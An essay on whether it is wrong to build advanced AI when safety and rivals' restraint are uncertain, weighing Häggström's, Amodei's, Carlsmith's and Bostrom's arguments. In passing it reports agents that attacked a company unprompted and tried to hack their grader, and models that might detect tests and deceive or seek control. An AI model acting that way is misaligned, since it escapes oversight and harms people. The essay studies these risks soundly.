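# Is It Wrong to Build Advanced AI When Safety and Restraint by Others Are Uncertain?

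## The act being judged and the kinds of restraint

The ethics of building advanced AI concerns whether companies, their founders and their employees may develop systems that could cause a catastrophe when nobody yet knows whether those systems will be safe or whether competitors would stop too. This became a practical question in the 2020s, when a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, were selling general-purpose AI systems to the public and the heads of those three had signed a warning that AI might lead to human extinction.

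Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though campaigners draw the line in different places. The *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, refers to systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". In the institute's press release for the same campaign, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) writes only "most cognitive tasks". The difference matters for a ban because a company could cross the lower bar well before the higher one. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, and also the research on how to do so. Catastrophe means human extinction,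 or a permanent loss of human control, caused by AI. A cyberattack that costs billions is also a grave harm, but the arguments about it are different because people can recover from it.

Developers' fears start from how little they understand their own models. Engineers train a frontier model on vast amounts of data and then test the result, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that people still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). The article also reports that a head of safety at the company put the chance of AI killing every human above 10%, which is one informed person's guess rather than a measured rate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gives two reasons for his alarm. The first is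 that AI systems have begun to help build more capable successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, which could outrun anyone's ability to understand and control the results. The second is that in the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers, and that the possible damage would grow from there. The step from very expensive damage to an irreversible loss of control is an extrapolation.

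### How the question became practical

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute on 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety released its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 300 people had signed it. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei. These three could sign the statement and keep building AI without contradicting themselves, because it doesn't specify who must do what about the danger.

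On 22 October 2025, scientists and public figures went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his essay urging the industry to slow down. Altman and Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, endorsed it at once, as Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, and Hassabis expressed support. President Trump rejected the proposal, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times attacked it as an attempt to hold China back, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A second essay, with an outline of legislation, followed on 30 November.

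Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from the extra months. He thinks an extra year or two now, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the case for restraint depends on timing as well as the size of the danger, and a developer who was right to continue in 2023 may be wrong to continue at the same speed in 2026.

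### Five acts that people call "building AI"

A company that trains a more capable model creates something that others can steal, copy or misuse, whatever the company does with it afterwards. If the company uses the model internally, it has the model write code and do research, often on the next model. Recursive self-improvement happens at this stage, and the company can also lose control of the model before releasing it. Release gives the public access to the model, which creates most of the benefits and most of the opportunities for misuse. A developer that trains a powerful model and keeps it for its own research therefore imposes much of the risk while sharing few of the benefits.

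Anthropic's own measures of late 2026 each restrain only one of the three acts. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, the company delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks, promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and held some newer models back from general release until its filters against misuse improved. The 2023 pause letter was similarly narrow. Its organisers explained in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they wanted to stop the training of larger models and did not object to the use of systems already on the market.

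Founding a company is a different sort of act because it adds a competitor. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls "the basic, haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He answered that a careful company could lower the risk from the whole industry by developing safety methods that others could adopt and by attracting staff and customers whom rivals would then have to win back with better practices. He concedes that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, which also speeds up the field. Whether founding Anthropic was right therefore depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe.

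Individual employees also face a decision, though a smaller one. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Joe Benton had left the company's safety team two weeks earlier to evaluate AI systems from outside. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that alignment research makes AI products more acceptable and more profitable, and so brings superintelligence closer. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method pioneered by a safety researcher that made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass audience. On his account, an engineer who trains larger models and a colleague who aligns them may both be contributing to the danger. His premise is open to dispute, because commercial firms might well have found other ways to make chatbots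 presentable.

### Wrong, blameworthy, permissible, required

Judging whether an act is wrong is different from judging whether the person who did it deserves blame. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle has done something she had strong reason not to do, but she does not deserve blame. A drunk driver who gets home without harming anyone has still acted wrongly and deserves blame. The driver's case matters more for AI because it shows that risk imposition, exposing other people to a chance of harm, can be wrong even when no harm results. A developer should therefore be judged by what it had reason to believe when it acted, even if everyone survived.

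Nielsen keeps the two judgements apart. He believes that many people who work on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, but he describes such researchers as well-intentioned. Good intentions do not settle whether they are to blame, because he holds that anyone working on highly general AI is morally obliged to investigate the risk with deep seriousness and to act on what they find, even against their own interests. A researcher who investigated thoroughly and reached a mistaken conclusion has an excuse that one who preferred not to look lacks.

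An act is permissible if it is not wrong, all things considered. It need not be required, or even admirable. Donating a kidney to a stranger is permissible, for example, but so is keeping it. Someone who thinks it is permissible to build frontier AI can therefore also think that an engineer who refuses to build it is behaving perfectly well. A stronger view is that if a careful developer really lowers the danger for everybody, then perhaps somebody careful ought to build. Amodei's argument for founding Anthropic tends toward this view, although he only needs to show that building is permissible to defend the company. Restraint can also be either required or optional. A company that stops may be doing only its duty, or it may be making a sacrifice that nobody could demand of it, and people might praise the decision in either case.

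### Three uncertainties

Nobody knows whether a much more capable system would cause a catastrophe if its developer took no special care. Nielsen compares the evidence with climate science in the early twentieth century, when leading scientists such as Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions about human-caused warming because they trusted different toy models. Decades of better models and observation resolved that dispute, but the one about superintelligence might not be resolved until a catastrophe happens.

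It is also uncertain whether safety techniques would prevent a catastrophe. These techniques include training methods that shape a model's behaviour, tools for looking inside it, filters against misuse, and tests before release. Amodei believes that developers can build AI safely and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In his critical commentary *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi finds no explanation of why Amodei believes developers can build AI safely, or of how Anthropic would notice if they could not. For a moral argument, safety techniques "work" only if they prevent the catastrophe. A technique can make the developer's own model behave well and still fail to protect anyone, because other people can strip out the safeguards or build a model without them. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth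 of further training made a freely available model far more helpful in generating pandemic agents.

These two uncertainties multiply. Suppose one person is certain that an unprotected system would be catastrophic but thinks the safety techniques fail only one time in ten. Another thinks there is a one in ten chance that the system is dangerous but expects the techniques to be useless. Both arrive at a 10% chance of catastrophe, but they should have different priorities. The first should care most about making the techniques even more reliable, while the second should start by seeking better evidence of whether the system is dangerous.

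The remaining uncertainty is whether others, meaning rival companies and governments, would hold back. Governments may want the technology whatever the companies say. The table shows what one developer's choice would lead to, on the assumption that a system without working safeguards would cause a catastrophe.

| | Others restrain | Others build |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety techniques work** | Building brings the benefits sooner. Holding back delays them. | Building keeps a careful developer at the front. Holding back leaves the field to developers who may not use the techniques. |
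| **Safety techniques fail** | Building causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. | Catastrophe threatens either way. Building may hasten it; holding back may gain some time, or only keep this developer from taking part. |

Building looks best where the techniques work and others build, and worst where the techniques fail and everyone else has stopped. The developer has to choose without knowing which situation it is in. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, imagines two rival countries. If yours rushes to superintelligence alone, the chance of extinction is 50%; if the rival gets there first, it is 60%; if neither rushes, it is 10%. Getting there first therefore lowers the risk by ten percentage points if the rival will rush regardless, but raises it by forty if the rival will wait. Only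 the rival's conduct differs between the two cases; your competence and motives are the same. The percentages are invented, and the argument for rushing gets weaker if you are the less careful of the two, as Carlsmith notes. The 10% figure also assumes that going slower makes development safer.

A developer's choices can affect which row and column of the table apply, so the table could mislead if it suggests that the developer can only forecast them. Amodei rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because how carefully developers train and test their systems changes the odds. A developer can also affect what its rivals do, since racing gives them a reason to race. Carlsmith warns that assuming the other side will never cooperate can be self-fulfilling.

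### Unilateral, coordinated and conditional restraint

Unilateral restraint means that one developer or country slows or stops whatever the others do. Carlsmith distinguishes two forms. A developer that is ahead can "burn a lead", which means using its head start for safety work without falling behind. Amodei says that Anthropic gave up part of a lead of several months when it held back a model called Mythos in 2026. Or a developer can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind, which gives up more but can continue after a lead would have run out. Carlsmith lists several motives for dropping out. One of them does not depend on results, since a developer may decide that it must not be the one to destroy humanity even if somebody else is going to.

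Coordinated restraint means that several developers or countries slow or stop together, by agreement or under law. Fishing boats in a harbour, for example, might agree on a quota, or the government might set one. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, describes a version for AI companies in which a pause begins when tests find dangerous capabilities, rather than on a set date. Coordination removes the fear that a rival will gain from one's caution, but it requires somebody who can check that everyone complies.

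Conditional restraint is a promise to slow or stop if others do the same. For example, a skipper might promise to keep to ten crates a day if every other boat does, and fish as much as she likes until then. Such a promise can start an agreement that nobody would have started alone, but the promiser may never have to give anything up. The newsletter Tech Trenches says an earlier Anthropic pledge applied only if every rival did the same, and dismisses it as one that "never has to be kept". The value of a conditional promise depends on how likely the condition is to be met and on whether the promiser does anything to bring it about.

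An objection to one kind of restraint often doesn't apply to another. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and developers can build AI safely. The first reason applies only to a pause that leaves those states out, while the other two would apply even to a universal pause. Zvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party.

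## The case that building is wrong until safety has been shown

Some critics believe that a developer must stop now, whatever its rivals do, because it can't show that its systems are safe. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, concludes that it is morally impermissible to build ever more powerful AI without "meaningful guarantees" that it will not one day kill everybody. Arranged as premises, his argument runs:

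1. Building ever more capable AI exposes everyone alive to a risk of being killed.
2. Exposing everyone to that risk is wrong unless the risk is very small.
3. The people who create the risk must show that it is very small before they go ahead.
4. AI developers have not shown this.
5. Therefore it is wrong for them to go ahead until they have.

Häggström supports the first premise with claims about AI's possible abilities and goals. He thinks a machine could far surpass humans at the skills needed to seize control, since evolution probably didn't bring human intelligence near the maximum and thinking doesn't seem to require brain cells. Unless developers align such a machine, it may pursue goals of its own, and almost any goal would give it reasons to protect itself and gather resources. He admits that people can reasonably disagree about when this will become possible. The second and third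 premises are moral, while the fourth rests on the weakness of current safety tests, since a clever enough model could recognise a test and behave deceptively.

### A taxi at an opening bridge

Häggström asks you to imagine sitting in a taxi with your two closest relatives. A bridge over a canal has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to OpenAI's Sam Altman in August 2025, deciding whether to release GPT-5.

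He thinks three differences make Altman's choice worse than the driver's. The driver knows the odds, but nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. Altman risks eight billion lives rather than four, although GPT-5 might also do far more good than saving five minutes. And Altman has asked almost nobody for permission, while the driver asks his passengers.

The difference in scale doesn't clearly count against Altman, because the benefits grow along with the harm. Suppose everyone in the taxi has 40 years left to live. With a 1% chance of death, each of them loses nearly five months of life on average, about 42,000 times the five minutes they would gain. If AI carried the same risk, each person would lose the same amount of life on average, but might get better medicine and a much higher income. Some people would accept that. So a risk that is insane to take on the bridge could be a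 hard decision for an AI company, especially if people would also die because of the wait.

### How small the risk must be

Häggström accepts some risk. He would let the driver attempt a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal crash, because that is far less than the risk of crossing a street. Crossing a street also has some tiny chance of starting a global catastrophe, just as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo started one in 1914. So the highest acceptable risk is above 10⁻³⁰.

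He then considers a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone. With 8 billion people alive, that comes to 8,000 deaths on average, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But he refuses to condemn the release on this calculation alone, because multiplying a tiny probability by a vast harm leads to absurd conclusions in other cases. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. Counting them raises the 8,000 deaths to 10 billion. Some of Bostrom's other estimates, which include people in distant galaxies, are so large that even a 10⁻³⁰ risk amounts to trillions of deaths on average, so anyone who took these calculations literally could never cross a street.

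The problem resembles Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is enough reason to live religiously. Decision theorists still disagree about when multiplying a small probability by the size of the outcome stops being a good guide, so Häggström takes the figure of 8,000 deaths seriously but does not treat it as proof.

The puzzle matters less for the risks Häggström believes are real. He puts the current danger from AI well into double-digit percentages. A 10% risk of killing everyone means 800 million deaths on average, counting only people alive today, and taking a risk that large seriously requires no special theory.

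### The Faust parameter

In his February 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, defined the "Faust parameter". It is the highest probability of existential catastrophe that a person would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson wrote that his own might be as high as 2%.

Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the level of extinction risk below which AI development may continue. Aaronson's 2% was the risk he would accept in exchange for knowledge, such as a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis or the true theory of quantum gravity, and not a forecast. In a later post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he did forecast a probability of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher probability that it would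 play a central part in saving humanity. He favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

A 2 percent risk of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Aaronson can accept that risk for himself, but a developer accepts it for everyone, including people who would not accept any such risk.

Häggström also warns against applying the threshold to one release at a time. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If each release carries a risk *p*, humanity's chance of surviving *n* releases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 2% per release, the chance of survival falls to 82% after ten releases and 67% after twenty. It drops below half, to 49%, at the 35th release, which fits Häggström's remark that extinction becomes more likely than survival after "a few dozen releases". To keep the total risk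 of 35 releases at 2%, the risk of each could be no more than about one in 1,700.

This calculation assumes the releases are independent. But developers share methods, and a single unknown fact might determine the outcome for all of them. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the shared method always produces lethal models and a 98% chance that it never does. If humanity survives the first release, the method must be safe, and the other 34 releases add no risk. The total risk is then 2% instead of 51%.

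But the formula doesn't need independence. It also holds if each release carries a 2% risk given that humanity has survived all the earlier ones. That figure should fall as safe releases accumulate if the new models resemble the old ones. It may rise if they are much more capable, just as a bridge that has carried a thousand bicycles may still collapse under a lorry. If a company correctly estimates the risk afresh before each release, and goes ahead whenever it is just under 2%, the risk accumulates as fast as Häggström says. A Faust parameter therefore makes more sense as a limit on the whole industry's total risk, but nobody is in charge of such a limit.

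### Igniting the atmosphere

AI developers are not the first people to risk everyone's lives. Before the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the bomb might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth, though most thought it would not. The project asked three of them, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, to investigate further.

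As Häggström tells it, their report found that ignition was very unlikely but did not rule it out, and called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations". Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but Häggström's point is that the people in charge didn't know it then. He notices similar wording in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, a project that, like the bomb, went ahead. That report judged that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and added that the risks needed further research.

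The history is a little less damning than it sounds, because Häggström dates the physicists' report to 1946, the year after the test. Its last sentence is therefore not good evidence of how confident they were on the day of the test.

The physicists were also in a better position than AI developers are. They could use known physics to calculate whether the air would burn, even if some measurements were missing, whereas nobody can calculate what a superintelligence would do. They thought the danger was remote, while Amodei, in a 2023 interview that Häggström cites, put the risk from AI at 10 to 25%. Anyone who thinks the Manhattan Project was wrong to go ahead should therefore object even more strongly to the AI companies, and even someone who thinks it was right can object to them, because they are taking a much bigger risk by their own estimate.

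### Who has to show what

Häggström accepts that people may dispute his double-digit estimate. He replies that developers must convincingly show that the risk is small before they deploy a model, and that critics don't have to show that it is large. A drug company must likewise satisfy the regulator that a new medicine is safe enough before selling it. It seems fair to treat AI developers similarly, since they choose to create the risk, profit from it and know the most about their own models.

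Sceptics would put the burden of proof on the people who predict doom. Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, writes that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence. But that is a rule about what to believe, and Häggström is proposing a rule about what to do. You can doubt that an untested pill is poisonous and still refuse to give it to a child. Chilson's rule does matter earlier in the argument, because without some evidence of danger developers would have nothing to disprove.

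A harder problem is that Häggström never says what would count as showing that AI is safe. He says only that his own Faust parameter is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk. He also argues that no finite amount of testing can cover every situation a model will meet. If no evidence could be good enough, then "wrong until safety has been shown" means "always wrong". But to condemn what companies are doing now, he only needs to claim that they fall far short of any reasonable standard. That claim is easy to accept when people inside the companies put the risk above 10%.

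The philosopher Hans Jonas defended a similar rule in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979. He argued that when people can't agree on what a powerful technology will do, they should give the bad prognosis more weight than the good one. Evolution takes small steps and can tolerate mistakes, he reasoned, whereas technology takes large steps quickly, and its effects soon become hard to reverse. He held that people may gamble with their own lives but never with the existence of humanity. He allowed that a leader might risk everything to avert a supreme evil, but not to gain a supreme good, because people can live without one. On this view, even a cure for every disease would not justify a risk of extinction.

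Jonas's rule is less helpful when every option has a bad prognosis. Even before the rise of AI, Aaronson thought that humanity had much more than a 2% chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century, from nuclear war, climate change or something else. If AI could prevent such a catastrophe, a developer could claim to be averting a supreme evil. The developer would then have to show that building AI lowers the total danger, which is at least as hard as showing that AI is safe.

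Caution does not always lead to a prohibition, either. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) argues that general intelligence is dangerous in itself, even if developers align it. He points out that humans have existed for only about 300,000 years and already threaten their own survival, while horseshoe crabs have lasted for over 450 million years without doing so. He infers a duty of caution but says explicitly that he is not asking anyone to abandon AI research. Justifying a ban would also require saying how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

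### If death is nearly certain

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. They titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they write, "We do not mean that as hyperbole." Chilson quotes this line, then dismisses their evidence as a chain of thought experiments.

If they are right, the moral verdict needs little further argument. The benefits of superintelligence can't compensate anyone for the risk, because nobody would be alive to enjoy them. Carlsmith's case for building it before a reckless rival does depends on the rival being more dangerous. If extinction were 99% likely whoever got there first, winning the race wouldn't reduce the risk. It would therefore be wrong for anyone to build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, however skilled, careful or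 well-intentioned they were, and governments should stop anyone who tried.

Häggström's argument doesn't require that much certainty. His second premise is only that the risk is too high to justify, and a 10% risk of killing everyone is five times what Aaronson would accept for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Someone who thinks Yudkowsky and Soares exaggerate the danger tenfold could still agree with Häggström. But at 10%, unlike at near-certainty, it matters how great the benefits are and whether a worse company would build the system anyway.

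People can also call for an immediate stop without being nearly certain of doom. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the probability that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at 50%, according to Infobae's *Expertos comparan el avance de la IA* (2026). He thinks companies should stop training new models even if no law or treaty requires it. Aaronson has also changed his view since 2023, though he is less specific. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post recommending Yudkowsky and Soares's book of the same name, he says he failed to see as far ahead as they did and that the least he can do is update his views.

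### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. His reasons overlap with Häggström's, but he puts more weight on competition. According to The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he considers Anthropic's safety efforts genuine but believes no company can responsibly develop AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He says people at Anthropic understand the stakes but feel they must build such AI first because they don't trust anyone else to act responsibly.

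The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports that Coxon called this a "hubristic gamble". He said that anyone who wants to solve alignment in a hurry should first be far more certain that there is no safer path. Häggström wants developers to show that their systems are safe, while Coxon wants them to show that they have to rush. A company with fairly good odds of success could still fail Coxon's test if it hadn't tried hard enough to arrange a slowdown.

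He left because he had concluded that progress was speeding up and was not under control, not because of any single breakthrough, according to Exame's *Aos 27 anos, ele trabalhou no ChatGPT e no Claude* (2026). He thinks the risk of current models taking over is minimal, but he worries about systems that can improve themselves, which he says could arrive as early as 2027. By October he was calling the companies extremely reckless. In news.at's *KI-Experte erneuert Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026), he said that nobody knows how to stop models from developing their own goals or has the safeguards to stop them from acting on those goals.

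Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so his warning is hard to dismiss as promotion for the company. But his sincerity doesn't make him right. Exame also reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called this sort of prediction completely false.

The reply from inside Anthropic supports Häggström's fourth premise more strongly. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%, publicly agreed with Coxon. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. If its own head of alignment science says there is no plan yet, Anthropic can hardly claim to have shown that superintelligence would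 be safe.

Hubinger, who stayed in his job, agrees with Coxon about the danger but disagrees about what to do while other companies keep building. Häggström recognises that company leaders may believe that someone else would build AI anyway, or that humanity is better off if they get there first. He notes that OpenAI began partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and that Anthropic and xAI began out of distrust of OpenAI. He says these beliefs explain why companies build but don't automatically excuse it. The leaders also can't plead ignorance, since they have talked about the danger for years. In LBC's *Anthropic whistleblower warns AI disaster could happen 'before close of decade'*, Coxon said that if governments fail to act, people may want to start blaming those who are "knowingly taking huge risks".

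### Would the standard have forbidden most technology?

Aaronson asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, electric power, cars, radio and the internet. None of them proved beforehand that their inventions were safe, and the world would be much poorer if they had been required to.

Häggström's standard is narrower than this objection assumes, because it applies only to the risk of killing everyone. Cars have killed people from the beginning, and societies responded with seat belts, driving tests and speed limits. Aaronson suggests a similar approach to AI when he says that wonder and curiosity should outweigh fear until chatbots do at least a small fraction of the harm that people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. Learning from accidents works well when people can recover from them, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction. The standard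 would probably have forbidden very few past inventions, although it might have delayed the Trinity test.

Nuclear power is a better example for Aaronson. He argues that campaigners in the 1970s and 1980s made reactors ever more expensive by assuming that any reactor cheap enough to compete could not be safe enough. The campaigners felt sure they were saving the future, but the world burned more fossil fuel instead, which made climate change worse. A meltdown at a power station can't kill everyone, so Häggström's standard would not have ruled out reactors. But people who demand more safety from AI could make a similar mistake if they ignore the harm of doing without it.

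The objection is strongest against Häggström's own example, GPT-5. OpenAI released it in August 2025, and it did not kill everyone. That doesn't prove that the release was permissible, just as getting home safely doesn't prove that the drunk driver was right to drive. But if nobody had good reason to think that GPT-5 could take over the world, his standard would have kept a useful product from millions of people for nothing. Aaronson also worries that the public will stop listening if campaigners treat every rude chatbot as a dangerous failure.

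The standard is more plausible if it applies only to systems that might be able to take over. Nobody knows in advance which model will be the first with that ability, so Häggström thinks it is sane to assume that it will be the next one. A developer who finds this assumption too strict needs a reliable way to recognise a dangerous model before building it.

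## The case that delay costs more than it saves

Häggström's taxi passengers could expect to live for decades if their driver waited for the bridge to close. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) thinks humanity is in a worse position, because everyone in the car is already dying. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Someone with severe heart disease may have only months to live. An operation might kill them today, but if it works they could have many more years in better health. Other writers have compared AI development to Russian roulette, but a person who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, while a heart patient who refuses surgery may still die within months.

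Disease, ageing and other causes kill about 62 million people a year. Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure the diseases and restore old people to youthful health. It could also help prevent wars and counter engineered pandemics. If he is right, every year of delay leads to the deaths of people whom the technology would have saved.

The argument surprised those who knew Bostrom for his earlier warnings about extinction. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls the paper a shock but notes that Bostrom has not withdrawn those warnings. The paper differs from them because Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. He sets aside the impersonal view, which also counts future people whose existence depends on our choice.

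### A threshold of 97%

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might face only the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07%. At that rate a person would live another 1,400 years on average. Call the probability that the launch kills everyone *x*. Launching raises life expectancy if

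(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing by 1,400 gives 1 − *x* > 1/35, so *x* must be below about 97%. The threshold is so high because the life that could be gained is 35 times as long as the life at risk.

The general version needs four symbols. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and *m*₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch. If a yearly risk never changes, average remaining life is one divided by that risk, so 40 years corresponds to an *m*₀ of 2.5%. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after the launch. A life without superintelligence is then worth *q*₀/*m*₀, and the gamble is worth (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁. The gamble is worth more if

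*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀)

The threshold falls if superintelligence does less for medicine. If people gained only 20 years, so that they had 60 left instead of 40, the highest risk worth taking would be 33% with no change in the quality of life. It would be 67% if the later years were twice as good as today's, and 93% if they were ten times as good. Even 33% is above the 10 to 25% that Amodei gave in 2023, so on his estimate people alive today would live longer on average with a launch that added only 20 years.

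### How long to wait

A patient can also postpone an operation until a better surgeon is available. In Bostrom's second calculation, the risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and shrinks by a fixed proportion every year as safety research advances, while people go on dying at the rate *m*₀. If the launch comes after *t* years, average remaining life is

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

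The first part counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies a person's chance of still being alive by the chance that the launch goes well and by the long life that follows. The symbol *r* stands for the speed of safety progress. If research removes a proportion *g* of the remaining risk each year, then *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). Average remaining life is highest when the launch comes after

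*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the figure in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't pay at all.

Suppose a system would have a 50% chance of killing everyone if launched today, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Then *r* is 0.105, the figure in brackets is 2.68, and the best wait is 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to 19%, and 21% of the people now alive have died of other causes. Average remaining life with this wait is about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch and 813 for a wait of 20 years.

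In the first year of delay, research cuts the risk from 50% to 45%, a gain of five percentage points. During that year, 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes. Half of them would have survived a launch, so the loss is about 1.25 points and waiting is clearly worth it. After 9.4 years, another year of research would cut the risk by only about two points, roughly equal to the loss from ordinary deaths.

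The table gives the best wait for other starting risks and rates of progress, taken from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
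| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast and very slow progress in safety research both favour an early launch. If research removes 90% of the risk each year, the system is fairly safe after two years. If it removes only 1%, waiting barely reduces the risk, and people who could have benefited from the system may die in the meantime. Long waits make sense only between these extremes, when the starting risk is high and research is slow but still useful. The results for slow progress are uncomfortable because they imply that humanity should accept more danger when it is worse at making AI safe.

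The assumed yearly death rate of 2.5% makes delay look more harmful than it is. At that rate, 200 million of the world's 8 billion people would die next year, over three times the actual figure of 62 million. An average of 40 remaining years of life is reasonable, but most of those deaths will come decades from now, when today's young people are old. With the actual rate of about 0.8% a year, the same formula gives a wait of nearly 20 years in the worked example instead of 9.4, and a launch at a risk of 6% instead of 19%. The true answer is somewhere between these results, because the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages.

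### Impatience, caution and the worse off

People often care less about benefits the later they come. Bostrom adds a discount of 3% a year, which lengthens the wait in the worked example from 9.4 years to 11.3. The discount changes the simple threshold much more. At that rate, an average of 1,400 more years is worth only about 33 years today, and the 40 years people already have left are worth about 18, so the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure is therefore correct only if people care as much about the year 3000 as about next year.

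Discounting can also shorten the wait if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, because an impatient person wants the better life soon. With a 3% discount and a later life twice as good as today's, the wait in the example falls to 6.7 years.

Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already has many. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom models this by valuing a life of *L* years at *L*^0.74, an exponent based on studies in health economics. This raises the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4, and the launch still carries a 21% risk of killing everyone.

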